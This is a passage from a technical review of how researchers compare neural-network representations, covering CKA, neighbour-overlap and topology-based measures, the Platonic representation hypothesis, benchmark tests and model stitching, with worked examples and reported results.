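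Researchers can measure functional similarity by model stitching. They train a small map, the stitcher, from a layer of one network to a layer of another, and let the second network finish the computation. Almudévar and Ortega proved that the extra loss of the best stitcher equals the usable information that the first layer lacks. Two representations are functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions. For example, a network's own computation maps each layer perfectly onto the next, but there may be no map back, because that computation can discard information.

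Measured similarity depends on which maps the stitcher may use. Between the second and third networks of the linear example, a stitcher that may use any linear map works perfectly in both directions, while one restricted to rotations and a common scale does not. Enlarging the family of allowed maps can never lower the similarity. In this account, the outputs therefore constrain what a predictor can read from the hidden layers, but they constrain the layers' geometry only as far as the family of maps is restricted.

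Almudévar and Ortega tested the account on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. When they fitted a map restricted to rotations and a common scale between two layers, the quality of the fit followed CKA closely, with an *R*² of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for RSA and 0.65 for SVCCA. These values come only from simple fully connected networks. On CIFAR-100, similarity was almost always at least as high for the 20 broad groups of images as for the 100 specific classes. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the share of pairs in which the stitched network kept more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much accuracy.

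Similar representations strictly imply similar function only when each layer can be reconstructed from the other without loss. The BERT experiment with deleted components showed that a high CKA does not establish this. Almudévar and Ortega also tested only supervised image classifiers, and compared them only within the same broad type of architecture. It is still unknown whether the relation holds as well in transformers, which produce most of today's output embeddings.

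## Neighbours, connections and distances between data points

Two representations can have a linear CKA of 0.999 even though almost every input has different closest neighbours in each. Suppose that 1,000 inputs form two clusters, 500 photographs of animals and 500 of vehicles. In both representations, one column is +10 for every animal and −10 for every vehicle. Ten further columns contain random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn independently for each representation, so the two share only the first column.

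1. The first column has a variance of 100 and each noise column a variance of 1, so each covariance matrix has one eigenvalue close to 100 and ten close to 1.
2. Apart from small chance overlaps, only the first column contributes to the numerator of CKA. The score is about 100² / (100² + 10 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,010, or 0.999.
3. Two animals are typically √20 ≈ 4.5 apart, and an animal and a vehicle √420 ≈ 20.5. Each animal's ten nearest neighbours are therefore animals, and the noise alone determines which ones.
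4. Two random choices of 10 from the other 499 animals share 10 / 499 of their members on average, so the overlap between neighbour lists is about 0.02.

The noise columns hold 9 per cent of the variance but only 0.1 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. In a real network, such columns could hold everything a layer encodes about an animal except that it is an animal. If one network arranged the animals by species and the other by background colour, CKA could still be about 0.999, because one large separation determines nearly the whole Gram matrix, as with shifted groups. Calibrating against shuffled inputs does not lower the score, because they score only about 0.001.

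Other measures look at other relations among the inputs, and each of them leaves something out too.

### Shared neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) compares lists of neighbours. Let *N*ₓ(*i*) be the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in representation *X*, and *N*ᵧ(*i*) the same set in *Y*. Then

mKNN = average over all *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

The score is 1 if all the lists match. The 0.02 in the cluster example is twice the chance level of 0.01 because both representations separate animals from vehicles. With 1,000 inputs, a permutation test would easily detect this excess, even though the representations do not agree at all within either cluster.

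A smaller *k* makes mKNN a finer comparison. In the example, the overlap is 0.02 for *k* = 10, 0.20 for *k* = 100 and 1 for *k* = 499, where each list contains all the other inputs in the cluster. The score does not depend on the order of the neighbours within a list, their distances or anything outside the list. Moving the vehicles ten times farther from the animals would change none of these lists.

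mKNN is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one representation contains more than the other. Suppose that one network encodes where and when a photograph was taken, and another only where. Close neighbours in the first network will be close in the second, but the reverse need not hold. Umar and Laio use a measure related to the information imbalance, which captures this difference. The information imbalance takes each input's nearest neighbour in one representation, finds that neighbour's rank in the other, and averages the ranks. The scale runs from near 0, when the first representation predicts the neighbours in the second, to about 1, when it does not. Computing it in both directions shows which representation is more informative.

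### Links that connect every input

You et al. introduced spanning-tree overlap, which they call *H*₀ skeleton overlap, to compare connections across the whole dataset. The minimum spanning tree connects all inputs with the smallest total link length. One way to build it is to go through all pairs from closest to farthest, linking a pair only if no chain of earlier links already connects it. For *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common.

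The table shows how this measure differs from the others by comparing an original arrangement of five points on a line with two altered ones. mKNN uses a single nearest neighbour here, and the triplet measure is explained below.

| Arrangement | Positions of P, Q, R, S, T | Links in the tree | Tree overlap | mKNN, *k* = 1 | Triplets in the same order | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | PQ, QR, RS, ST | | | | |
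| T moved | 0, 1, 3, 7, −8 | PQ, QR, RS, PT | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Gaps reversed | 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 | PQ, QR, RS, ST | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Moving T to the other end of the line changes one of the four links, and only T gets a new nearest neighbour. Reversing the gaps changes no links, because the points keep their order, but three of the five points get a new nearest neighbour. The arrangement with reversed gaps is closer to the original by tree overlap and CKA, while the one with T moved is closer by mKNN and the triplets.

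Spanning-tree overlap does not depend on the lengths of the links, and it gives every link the same weight. In the cluster example, each tree has 998 links inside the clusters and one that joins animals to vehicles, so that one link hardly affects the score. The expected overlap is about 0.004, because random trees within a cluster of 500 share 1 link in 250.

### The order of distances

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, compare the order of distances instead. Their triplet similarity index is the share of triplets of data points A, B, C in which the same point, B or C, is closer to A in both representations.

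If ties are rare, two independent representations score 0.5 on average, regardless of the number of inputs, the width of the layers or the distribution of the data. In the cluster example the index is 0.75, because about half of the triplets compare a member of A's own cluster with a member of the other cluster, and the two representations always agree on these. They agree on the rest half the time by chance.

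Soares and colleagues proved that, without ties, the index equals 1 exactly when mKNN equals 1 for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 2. Below 1, the two scores can differ widely. In the cluster example, the index is 0.75 and mKNN is 0.02. Among 1,000 inputs, only about 2 per cent of triplets include one of A's ten nearest neighbours, so the index mostly reflects the coarse arrangement of the inputs.

The triplet index is much less sensitive to outliers than CKA, because moving a few inputs any distance can change only the triplets that contain at least one of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, moving one far enough could bring CKA between the original and the altered copy down to about 0.001, while the triplet index would fall by at most 0.0003. The index is also easy to estimate, since a random sample of 10,000 triplets gives a standard error of at most 0.005 for a dataset of any size.

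The index gives a tiny difference between the A–B and A–C distances the same weight as a huge one. It also compares only distances from the same input. Soares and colleagues therefore define a quadruplet version, which checks whether A is closer to B than C is to D.

### Groups that merge as the distance grows

Representation topology divergence (RTD) takes the lengths of connections into account. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, RTD divides the Euclidean distances in each representation by their 90th percentile, then links inputs whose distance is at most a given threshold. As the threshold rises, separate groups merge until everything is connected. RTD adds up the lengths of the threshold ranges over which groups are still separate in one representation but already merged in a graph that combines the links of both. By default, it averages the result over ten random subsets of 500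 inputs.

Without the division by the percentile, the points in the original five-point arrangement merge at thresholds 1, 2, 4 and 8. Adding the links from the arrangement with reversed gaps lowers these thresholds to 1, 1, 2 and 2. The delays total 15 − 6 = 9, whereas spanning-tree overlap showed no difference. With T moved, the delays total 0 because T joins the others at a threshold of 8 in both arrangements. Counting connected groups alone therefore does not detect that T's link has moved from S to P.

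The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes tests of RTD on two convolutional networks. RTD between each network's current and final activations fell during training. RTD between trained models also correlated well with how often their predictions differed, though the survey calls for more experiments on this. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) points out that RTD has no upper limit and depends on the sample size, which makes its values hard to compare between studies. The paper proposes a normalised version.

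### Scores for single inputs

An average over all inputs can also hide a small group of inputs that two networks represent very differently. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) gives each input its own score. After the columns of activations are centred, the score is the cosine between the input's row in one network's Gram matrix and its row in the other's. Like CKA, this score does not change when the activations are rotated or rescaled.

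In one study, pairs of networks of the same design were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. CKA between their last hidden layers was above 0.9, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images had average similarity scores below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the labels of the lowest-scoring images, most of which were misclassified.

In these networks, inputs with higher scores also shared more of their nearest neighbours. But the score, like CKA, emphasises high-variance directions. In the cluster example, every input scores above 0.99 although the neighbour lists are nearly unrelated. The pointwise score therefore shows which inputs two networks represent differently only if the difference is large compared with the main directions of variation. Comparing each input's neighbour lists, as mKNN does before averaging, avoids this limitation.

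### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The choice among these measures matters most for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim by Huh and colleagues that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They named it after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

The finding that better language models resemble vision models more closely came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The researchers computed mKNN with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

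Huh and colleagues hypothesise that models are becoming more alike and that they are approaching a model of reality, defined as a probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the second claim, arguing that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Similarity scores cannot settle this point because they compare models only with one another, and two models could agree by sharing the same errors.

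### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, a total of 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and their similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration against shuffled captions.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
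|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They named the narrower claim, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. If two geometries match completely, their neighbours also match, but the converse does not hold.

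A correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, so the result for linear CKA is less clear than the result for debiased CKA. The 204 pairs are also not independent observations, because each language model appears in 17 of them.

The evidence that models disagree about the distances between neighbours is weaker. It comes from RBF CKA with a bandwidth so narrow that almost any two representations score close to 1 before calibration. The calibrated scores were close to 0, but they would be low even if the distances matched fairly well.

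### Connections across the whole dataset

You and colleagues objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on the size of their inner products. To separate the two differences, they measured agreement in relations and in magnitudes at both local and global scales, using mKNN for local relations and spanning-tree overlap for global ones.

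On the same 204 pairs, calibrated spanning-tree overlap also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with calibrated mKNN was 0.968.

The score of 0.968 is weaker evidence of convergence beyond neighbourhoods than it seems, because the tree consists largely of links between close neighbours. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour. When the procedure reaches that link, the input has no other links yet, so no chain can already connect the pair. Two inputs can be each other's nearest neighbour and share one link, so 1,024 inputs have at least 512 such links, about half of the tree's 1,023. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long. The score could therefore follow mKNN closely even if models disagreed about how distant groups are connected.

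They then added a requirement that distances match. A shared link between two inputs counts fully only if its length is the same in both representations, after division by each representation's 90th-percentile distance. Otherwise its weight is

exp(−|log *d*ₓ − log *d*ᵧ| / τ)

where *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ are the two lengths and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. The table gives the share of the original calibrated score that remained, and the average rank correlation between the score and model size within each family of models.

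| τ | mKNN retained | Tree overlap retained | Correlation with language-model size (mKNN / tree) | Correlation with vision-model size (mKNN / tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.41 |
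| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.36 / −0.17 |

Some of this decline is automatic, as You and colleagues note, because a stricter requirement can only lower the score. Once τ is far below the typical mismatch, reducing it tenfold cuts the score roughly tenfold for any two representations whose distances are not identical. The last rows of the retention columns therefore show little more than that the distances do not match exactly. The 85.6 per cent at τ = 1 corresponds to an average mismatch of roughly 17 per cent, so the distances of shared neighbours are not very different. But unrelated models might come almost as close if the distances between neighbours vary little within each model.

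The correlations with model size are better evidence, because scaling all the scores down by the same factor would not affect them. Both weaken, but at τ = 0.1 the correlation with language-model size has fallen by half or more, while the correlation with vision-model size is still above 0.7. Larger vision models therefore agree more closely with language models even when distances have to match fairly well. The pattern was similar for videos with text, and when You and colleagues replaced Euclidean distances with cosine similarities or with a distance adapted to the local shape of the data.

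### What 1,024 captions can show

Both re-examinations use the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as the original test, so they are not independent evidence, and they share the limits of a small dataset. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of the pairs, and the photograph nearest to a picture of a car may not show a very similar car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million pairs. With DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA as the language model, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1. The overlap between two vision models or two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. The rise in vision-language overlap with language-model capability also disappeared at one million pairs for *k* = 10.

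When *k* was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size, the overlap stayed level as the collection grew, and it again rose with capability. This is not evidence of detailed agreement, as the cluster example shows. The two representations there share only the division into clusters, yet the overlap is 0.02 both with 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10 and with 100,000 inputs and *k* = 1,000. If *k* stays at 10 with 100,000 inputs, the overlap falls to 0.0002.

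*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly a scale effect, because an input's *k* nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, who enlarged the collection to make the test finer. The two papers differ mainly in what they mean by convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* treats each relation, scale and tolerance as a separate criterion and describes what two models share by the set of criteria they meet. Koepke and colleagues hold that models with one shared representation would have to agree at every scale.

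An overlap of 0.008 is also about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs, so the models agree more than they would by chance. But some of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

In a second test, Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs and long captions written by Google's Gemini model. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent as high as CKA between vision models, but for RSA the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. The first three principal components carried 80 per cent of CKA's weight. RSA computed from these three alone was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the others. As in the cluster example, the models agree more on the largest directions than on the rest.

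Averaging the images in each of the 1,000 classes and comparing only the averages gave a cross-modal RSA of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. This is more direct evidence than the spanning tree for You and colleagues' claim that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods, because most of the distances compared are between unrelated classes.

Koepke and colleagues also write that the gap is largest for fine-grained structure, but their own figures do not fully support this. Within a single class, cross-modal RSA reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision models' level, a smaller gap than for all images together.

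Huh and colleagues had anticipated that differences between the information in pictures and captions could limit how similar the models become. In the ImageNet test, agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the level between vision models. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's four authors, for discussing their disagreements with them, but do not report that he changed his view.

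### Newer models and better captions

The language models in both re-examinations come from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2023 or earlier. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including much newer ones. They fitted a line to the models from the original study and checked whether it predicted the similarity of models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, on at least one benchmark. The line predicted similarity worse than the newer models' average did on four tests of knowledge and reasoning (*R*² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (*R*² = 0.30), and for the prediction of Wikipedia text (*R*² = 0.49).

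Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that the captions are to blame. They compared 21 language models, from BLOOMZ to the Qwen and DeepSeek families, with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between mKNN and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depended on the captions:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
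|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions used in the original study (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long descriptions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The results with shortened descriptions suggest that caption quality matters more than length. But with only 21 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, which includes the 0.46 found with the Wikipedia captions. The advantage of better captions is therefore not firmly established.

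The two studies also address different questions. A correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest ones have stopped improving, and Koepke and colleagues tested whether they had by extending the trend line from the older models. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

The researchers found no significant correlation between similarity to vision models and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.73. They suggest that similarity to vision models is related to knowledge about the world, not general ability. This would explain part of the disagreement over newer models if much of those models' recent progress has been in reasoning.

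On the Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues found an mKNN of 0.143 between the most similar layers of DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, which means that on average between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. For the most similar layers of two vision models, more than five were the same. With better captions, the mKNN between vision and language models rose above 0.3, higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are trained to match pictures with their captions. However, CLIP accepts only 77 tokens at a time and SigLIP 2 only 64, so the researchers had to split longer captions.

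Reducing each layer to about 100 principal components preserved most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. The shared part is therefore small compared with the whole representation. But it is more than a single division into clusters, because keeping only a few components made the agreement collapse.

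## Tests on networks with known differences

Researchers have no independent way to know how similar two networks are, so they have to check similarity measures against other things they know about the networks. The *ReSi* benchmark uses two kinds of check. In grounding by prediction, two networks should get a lower similarity score the more their predictions differ. In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks that should differ in a known way, and pairs from the same group should score higher than pairs from different groups.

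Grounding by prediction assumes that networks with similar outputs also have similar internal representations. This need not be true, so a low similarity score for such a pair is not necessarily a mistake. Grounding by design assumes that the difference in training changed the representations.

The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues was an early test in which the networks' design determined the expected result. Ding and colleagues instead based their tests on how networks behave. They required a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and to ignore changes that do not, such as a new random seed (specificity). They took the representation with the best probe accuracy as a reference, recorded how far every other representation's accuracy fell below it, and correlated those gaps with the dissimilarity scores. They also ran tests using robustness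 to unfamiliar data in place of probe accuracy.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024) removes groups of units from a network and compares similarity scores with the resulting change in the network's own performance.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* covers 24 measures, seven datasets and 14 architectures: four networks that classify the nodes of a graph, three language models (BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B) and seven image classifiers. Two of its six tests rely on differences in the networks' predictions, and four rely on differences known by design. The table gives results for linear CKA and for Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours. It covers BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on photographs from 100 classes.

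| Test | What should lower the similarity score | BERT: CKA | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A larger gap in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Outputs | A larger difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | Training with different shares of random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | Training with an added feature that gives away the label more or less reliably | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
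| Augmentation | Training with different amounts of altered data | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | A larger distance between two layers of one network | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The accuracy, output and layer-order rows are rank correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better. The other three rows are areas under the precision–recall curve. This area measures how early same-group pairs appear when all pairs of networks are listed from most to least similar, and it is 1 if they all come first. With four groups of five networks, 40 of the 190 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random order would give about 0.21.

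CKA separated the ResNet18 networks perfectly by how far they relied on the shortcut, but it scored only 0.38 on BERT, not far above chance. The three best measures on BERT, all of which compare neighbours, reached only 0.64. The low BERT scores may be partly due to how the networks were trained. The BERT models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds, and differences left over from pretraining could hide the effect of a shortcut learned in fine-tuning, whereas the ResNets were trained from scratch.

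The accuracy test is also hard for any measure because its ten networks differ only in their random seed, so their accuracies may be too close to rank reliably. The output test provides more information because it compares predictions input by input, and CKA did much better on it for BERT.

When results were combined across all tests and models, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. It came first for language even though 12 of the other 23 measures did better at detecting shortcuts in BERT. No measure did well on all three kinds of network, although Jaccard similarity came first for vision and neighbour-based measures did well on graphs.

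Small preprocessing choices also mattered. Procrustes distance scored 0.86 on BERT's random-label test, but 0.49 when each representation was first scaled to the same overall size. The size of the activations therefore probably depended on how many random labels a network had memorised. CKA ignores overall size, so it would miss such a difference.

Every test except layer order uses only the last hidden layer, so the results are little evidence of how well the measures compare earlier layers. The researchers checked that each group behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside. A measure that correctly detected such a difference would get a lower score.

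### Similarity scores and behaviour

The tests in *ReSi* mostly compare networks of the same design. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models of many designs, using their second-to-last layers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and applied it to 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. They compared the models' decisions in several ways, such as which images they got right and which classes they confused. The table shows how closely each measure's scores followed the similarity of these decisions.

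| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

Linear predictivity, a standard method in neuroscience, measures how accurately a linear regression predicts one model's activations from another's. It did badly partly because the regression predicted untrained networks' activations well from those of trained networks.

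The correlation of 0.64 overstates how well CKA would distinguish two good models. The comparison included untrained versions of four networks, which both behaviour and the geometric measures easily separate from trained ones, so some of the agreement with behaviour reflects only this difference. Procrustes similarity separated the two groups by 3.70 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.53 for CCA. The behavioural comparison also assumes a linear classifier and a single task, object recognition.

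The best measure also depends on what researchers want to detect. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, was the best of the eight measures at telling convolutional networks from transformers, though the two types behaved much alike. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses architecture and training method, rather than behaviour, as the ground truth. A measure that separates the two types would therefore count as successful there, but separating them would add little to its score on a test based on behaviour.

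*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* used CKA to predict behaviour instead of using behaviour to test CKA. It paired each of 23 open-weight language models with itself and every other model, giving 276 pairs. CKA on 1,000 Wikipedia texts, averaged over all pairs of layers, ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. Each pair then played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks.

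Pairs of more similar models cooperated better. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint for a secret word and its partner tried to guess the word. In a regression that controlled for each model's general ability at the game, the most similar pair made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar pair. More similar pairs also did better at contributing to a common fund and at dividing a dollar. On the creative tasks, they produced fewer distinct answers, but the quality of the answers showed no clear trend.

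Similarity remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for differences in general knowledge and size, whether the two models were identical or from the same family, and whether they shared a tokenizer. In one game, where players guess two-thirds of the average of their numbers, the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for how different the players' choices were. Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted the outcomes best, which suggests that a shared treatment of words matters more than later processing.

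The result is good evidence that CKA carries information about behaviour, but it does not show that similar representations cause cooperation. Models trained on overlapping data could have both similar activations and similar habits, and the study could not measure that overlap. Some of the scores are also doubtful. The least similar pair, with a score of 0.11, was Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, which belong to the same family and both have units with extremely large values. Such outliers can determine CKA, so the score may be a poor measure of how similar the rest of their activations are.

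### What a high score implies about linear readouts

One reason to expect geometry and behaviour to be related is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA measures how closely two layers agree on such readouts, averaged over many tasks:

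1. Let the task *z* be a list of target numbers, one for each of the *n* inputs. Choose the weights *w* that maximise *z*ᵀ*Xw* / *n* − *b*‖*w*‖² / 2. The first term rewards a readout *Xw* that matches the targets, and the second penalises large weights.
2. The best weights are *X*ᵀ*z* / (*bn*). The readout is therefore *Kz* apart from a constant factor, where *K* is the centred Gram matrix. For the other layer it is *Lz*.
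3. The inner product of the two readouts is *z*ᵀ*KLz*. If the targets are random, uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, this averages ⟨*K*, *L*⟩, the numerator of CKA.
4. Dividing by the same quantity for each layer compared with itself, as CKA does, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tasks differ in weight in the example of the square and its copy stretched by 3. If each task is scaled so that *z* has length 1, separating A and B from C and D gives *Kz* = 4*z* and *Lz* = 36*z*, so the agreement is 4 × 36 = 144. For separating A and C from B and D, it is 4 × 4 = 16. Separating the two diagonals contributes nothing, because no linear readout can do it in either representation. The first task therefore contributes 90 per cent of the total of 160, which is the numerator from the original example.

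This explains why CKA can be high even when a particular task is readable from only one of the two layers. CKA is 0.994 between the stretched square and the version without its second unit because the task that both versions still support dominates the average. The average also covers every possible assignment of targets to inputs, including arbitrary ones that no network would need. A researcher interested in particular tasks can put those into the formula instead.

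Penalising the variance of the readout instead of the size of its weights gives a different measure, the mean squared canonical correlation. This is why CCA ignores how strongly a layer represents a feature. Using both penalties gives a ridge regression readout.

Harvey and colleagues also compared the average difference between readouts with Procrustes distance, after scaling both representations to the same total variance. Procrustes distance is the stricter measure, because a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average, but the reverse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. For example, if the average squared difference between readouts is 0.01, the Procrustes distance can be at most 0.38 when the difference between the Gram matrices has a participation ratio (effective number of dimensions) of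 2, but as much as 1 when the ratio is 100. The maximum possible distance is 1.41.

### The same geometry from differently organised units

Two networks can have similar readouts even when their units do different jobs. CKA ignores rotations, so it can give a score of 1 when comparing a layer in which each unit responds to one class with a layer in which every unit responds to several. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between decoding, which concerns how inputs are arranged in the space of units, and encoding, which concerns how units are arranged according to their responses to the inputs.

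One test used small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra training term that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups labelled about 98.5 per cent of images correctly. The table gives each group's similarity to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
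| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row compares the distances between units in the two networks, without needing to know which unit corresponds to which. In the specialised networks, units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other. The effect on performance was much smaller. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks were 28.2 per cent accurate and the ordinary networks 31.8 per cent.

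CKA's insensitivity here follows from its definition and is an advantage for many purposes. It becomes a problem when someone cites a high CKA as evidence that two networks contain the same circuits, or that a model is organised like a part of the brain. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a subset of about 5 per cent of the neurons, even one chosen at random, was enough to bring CKA with the whole population close to its maximum. A model could therefore match a brain area well on CKA while having no counterpart for most of the area's types of neuron.

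### Model stitching

Model stitching measures functional similarity by testing whether one layer can replace another. The sender network supplies the first layers, and the receiver network finishes the computation. Researchers freeze both networks and train only a small map between them, called the stitching layer. Stitching succeeds if the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver on its own.

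Stitching can show three things that CKA cannot:

- Its result is a loss of accuracy, which has a meaning without any reference to chance levels or other pairs of networks.
- It ignores differences that the receiver does not use. When Davari and colleagues moved one class of images in a direction that the classifier ignores, CKA fell towards 0, but a stitched network would have lost nothing.
- It has a direction. The stretched square can stand in for the version without the second unit, but not the other way round, whereas CKA is the same in both directions.

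Stitching takes much more computation because each pair of layers needs its own trained map. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by proving that the alignment of two kernels can bound the error after stitching.

Early experiments found that networks trained from different random seeds could be stitched at matching layers with little loss, which many researchers took as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each one to every block of the others, including blocks that did not match. Stitching succeeded whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, even if the two were far apart. It mostly failed with untrained networks, so the stitching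 layer was not powerful enough to solve the task alone.

Stitching a late layer into an early one may work because the late layer still holds whatever the early layer needs, or because the stitching layer gives the receiver unusual activations that happen to produce the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues could not tell which, but Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They stitched networks to themselves and trained separate detectors to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. When they fed the output of a ResNet-18's last block back into the layers after its first block, the network kept its full accuracy, but the detector identified the stitched activations as abnormal every time.

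Stitching accuracy also failed the basic check of identifying a layer as most similar to itself, doing so in only 64 per cent of cases for ResNet-18 and 24 per cent for a small vision transformer, whereas CKA always did. By the last block, a classifier has largely sorted the images into classes, so the stitching layer only has to map each class to some pattern that the receiving network will label correctly.

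Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between networks with little in common. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then assigned each colour a digit as its label, trained a stitching layer on the colour patches alone, and reached 100 per cent accuracy. The table shows further experiments in which the receiver was trained on ImageNet or birdsong. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

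| Sender | Receiver | Baseline | Stitched before the third block | Stitched before the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in 1,000 clusters | ImageNet | 76.1% | 96.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Birdsong | 78.0% | 25.0% | 88.4% |

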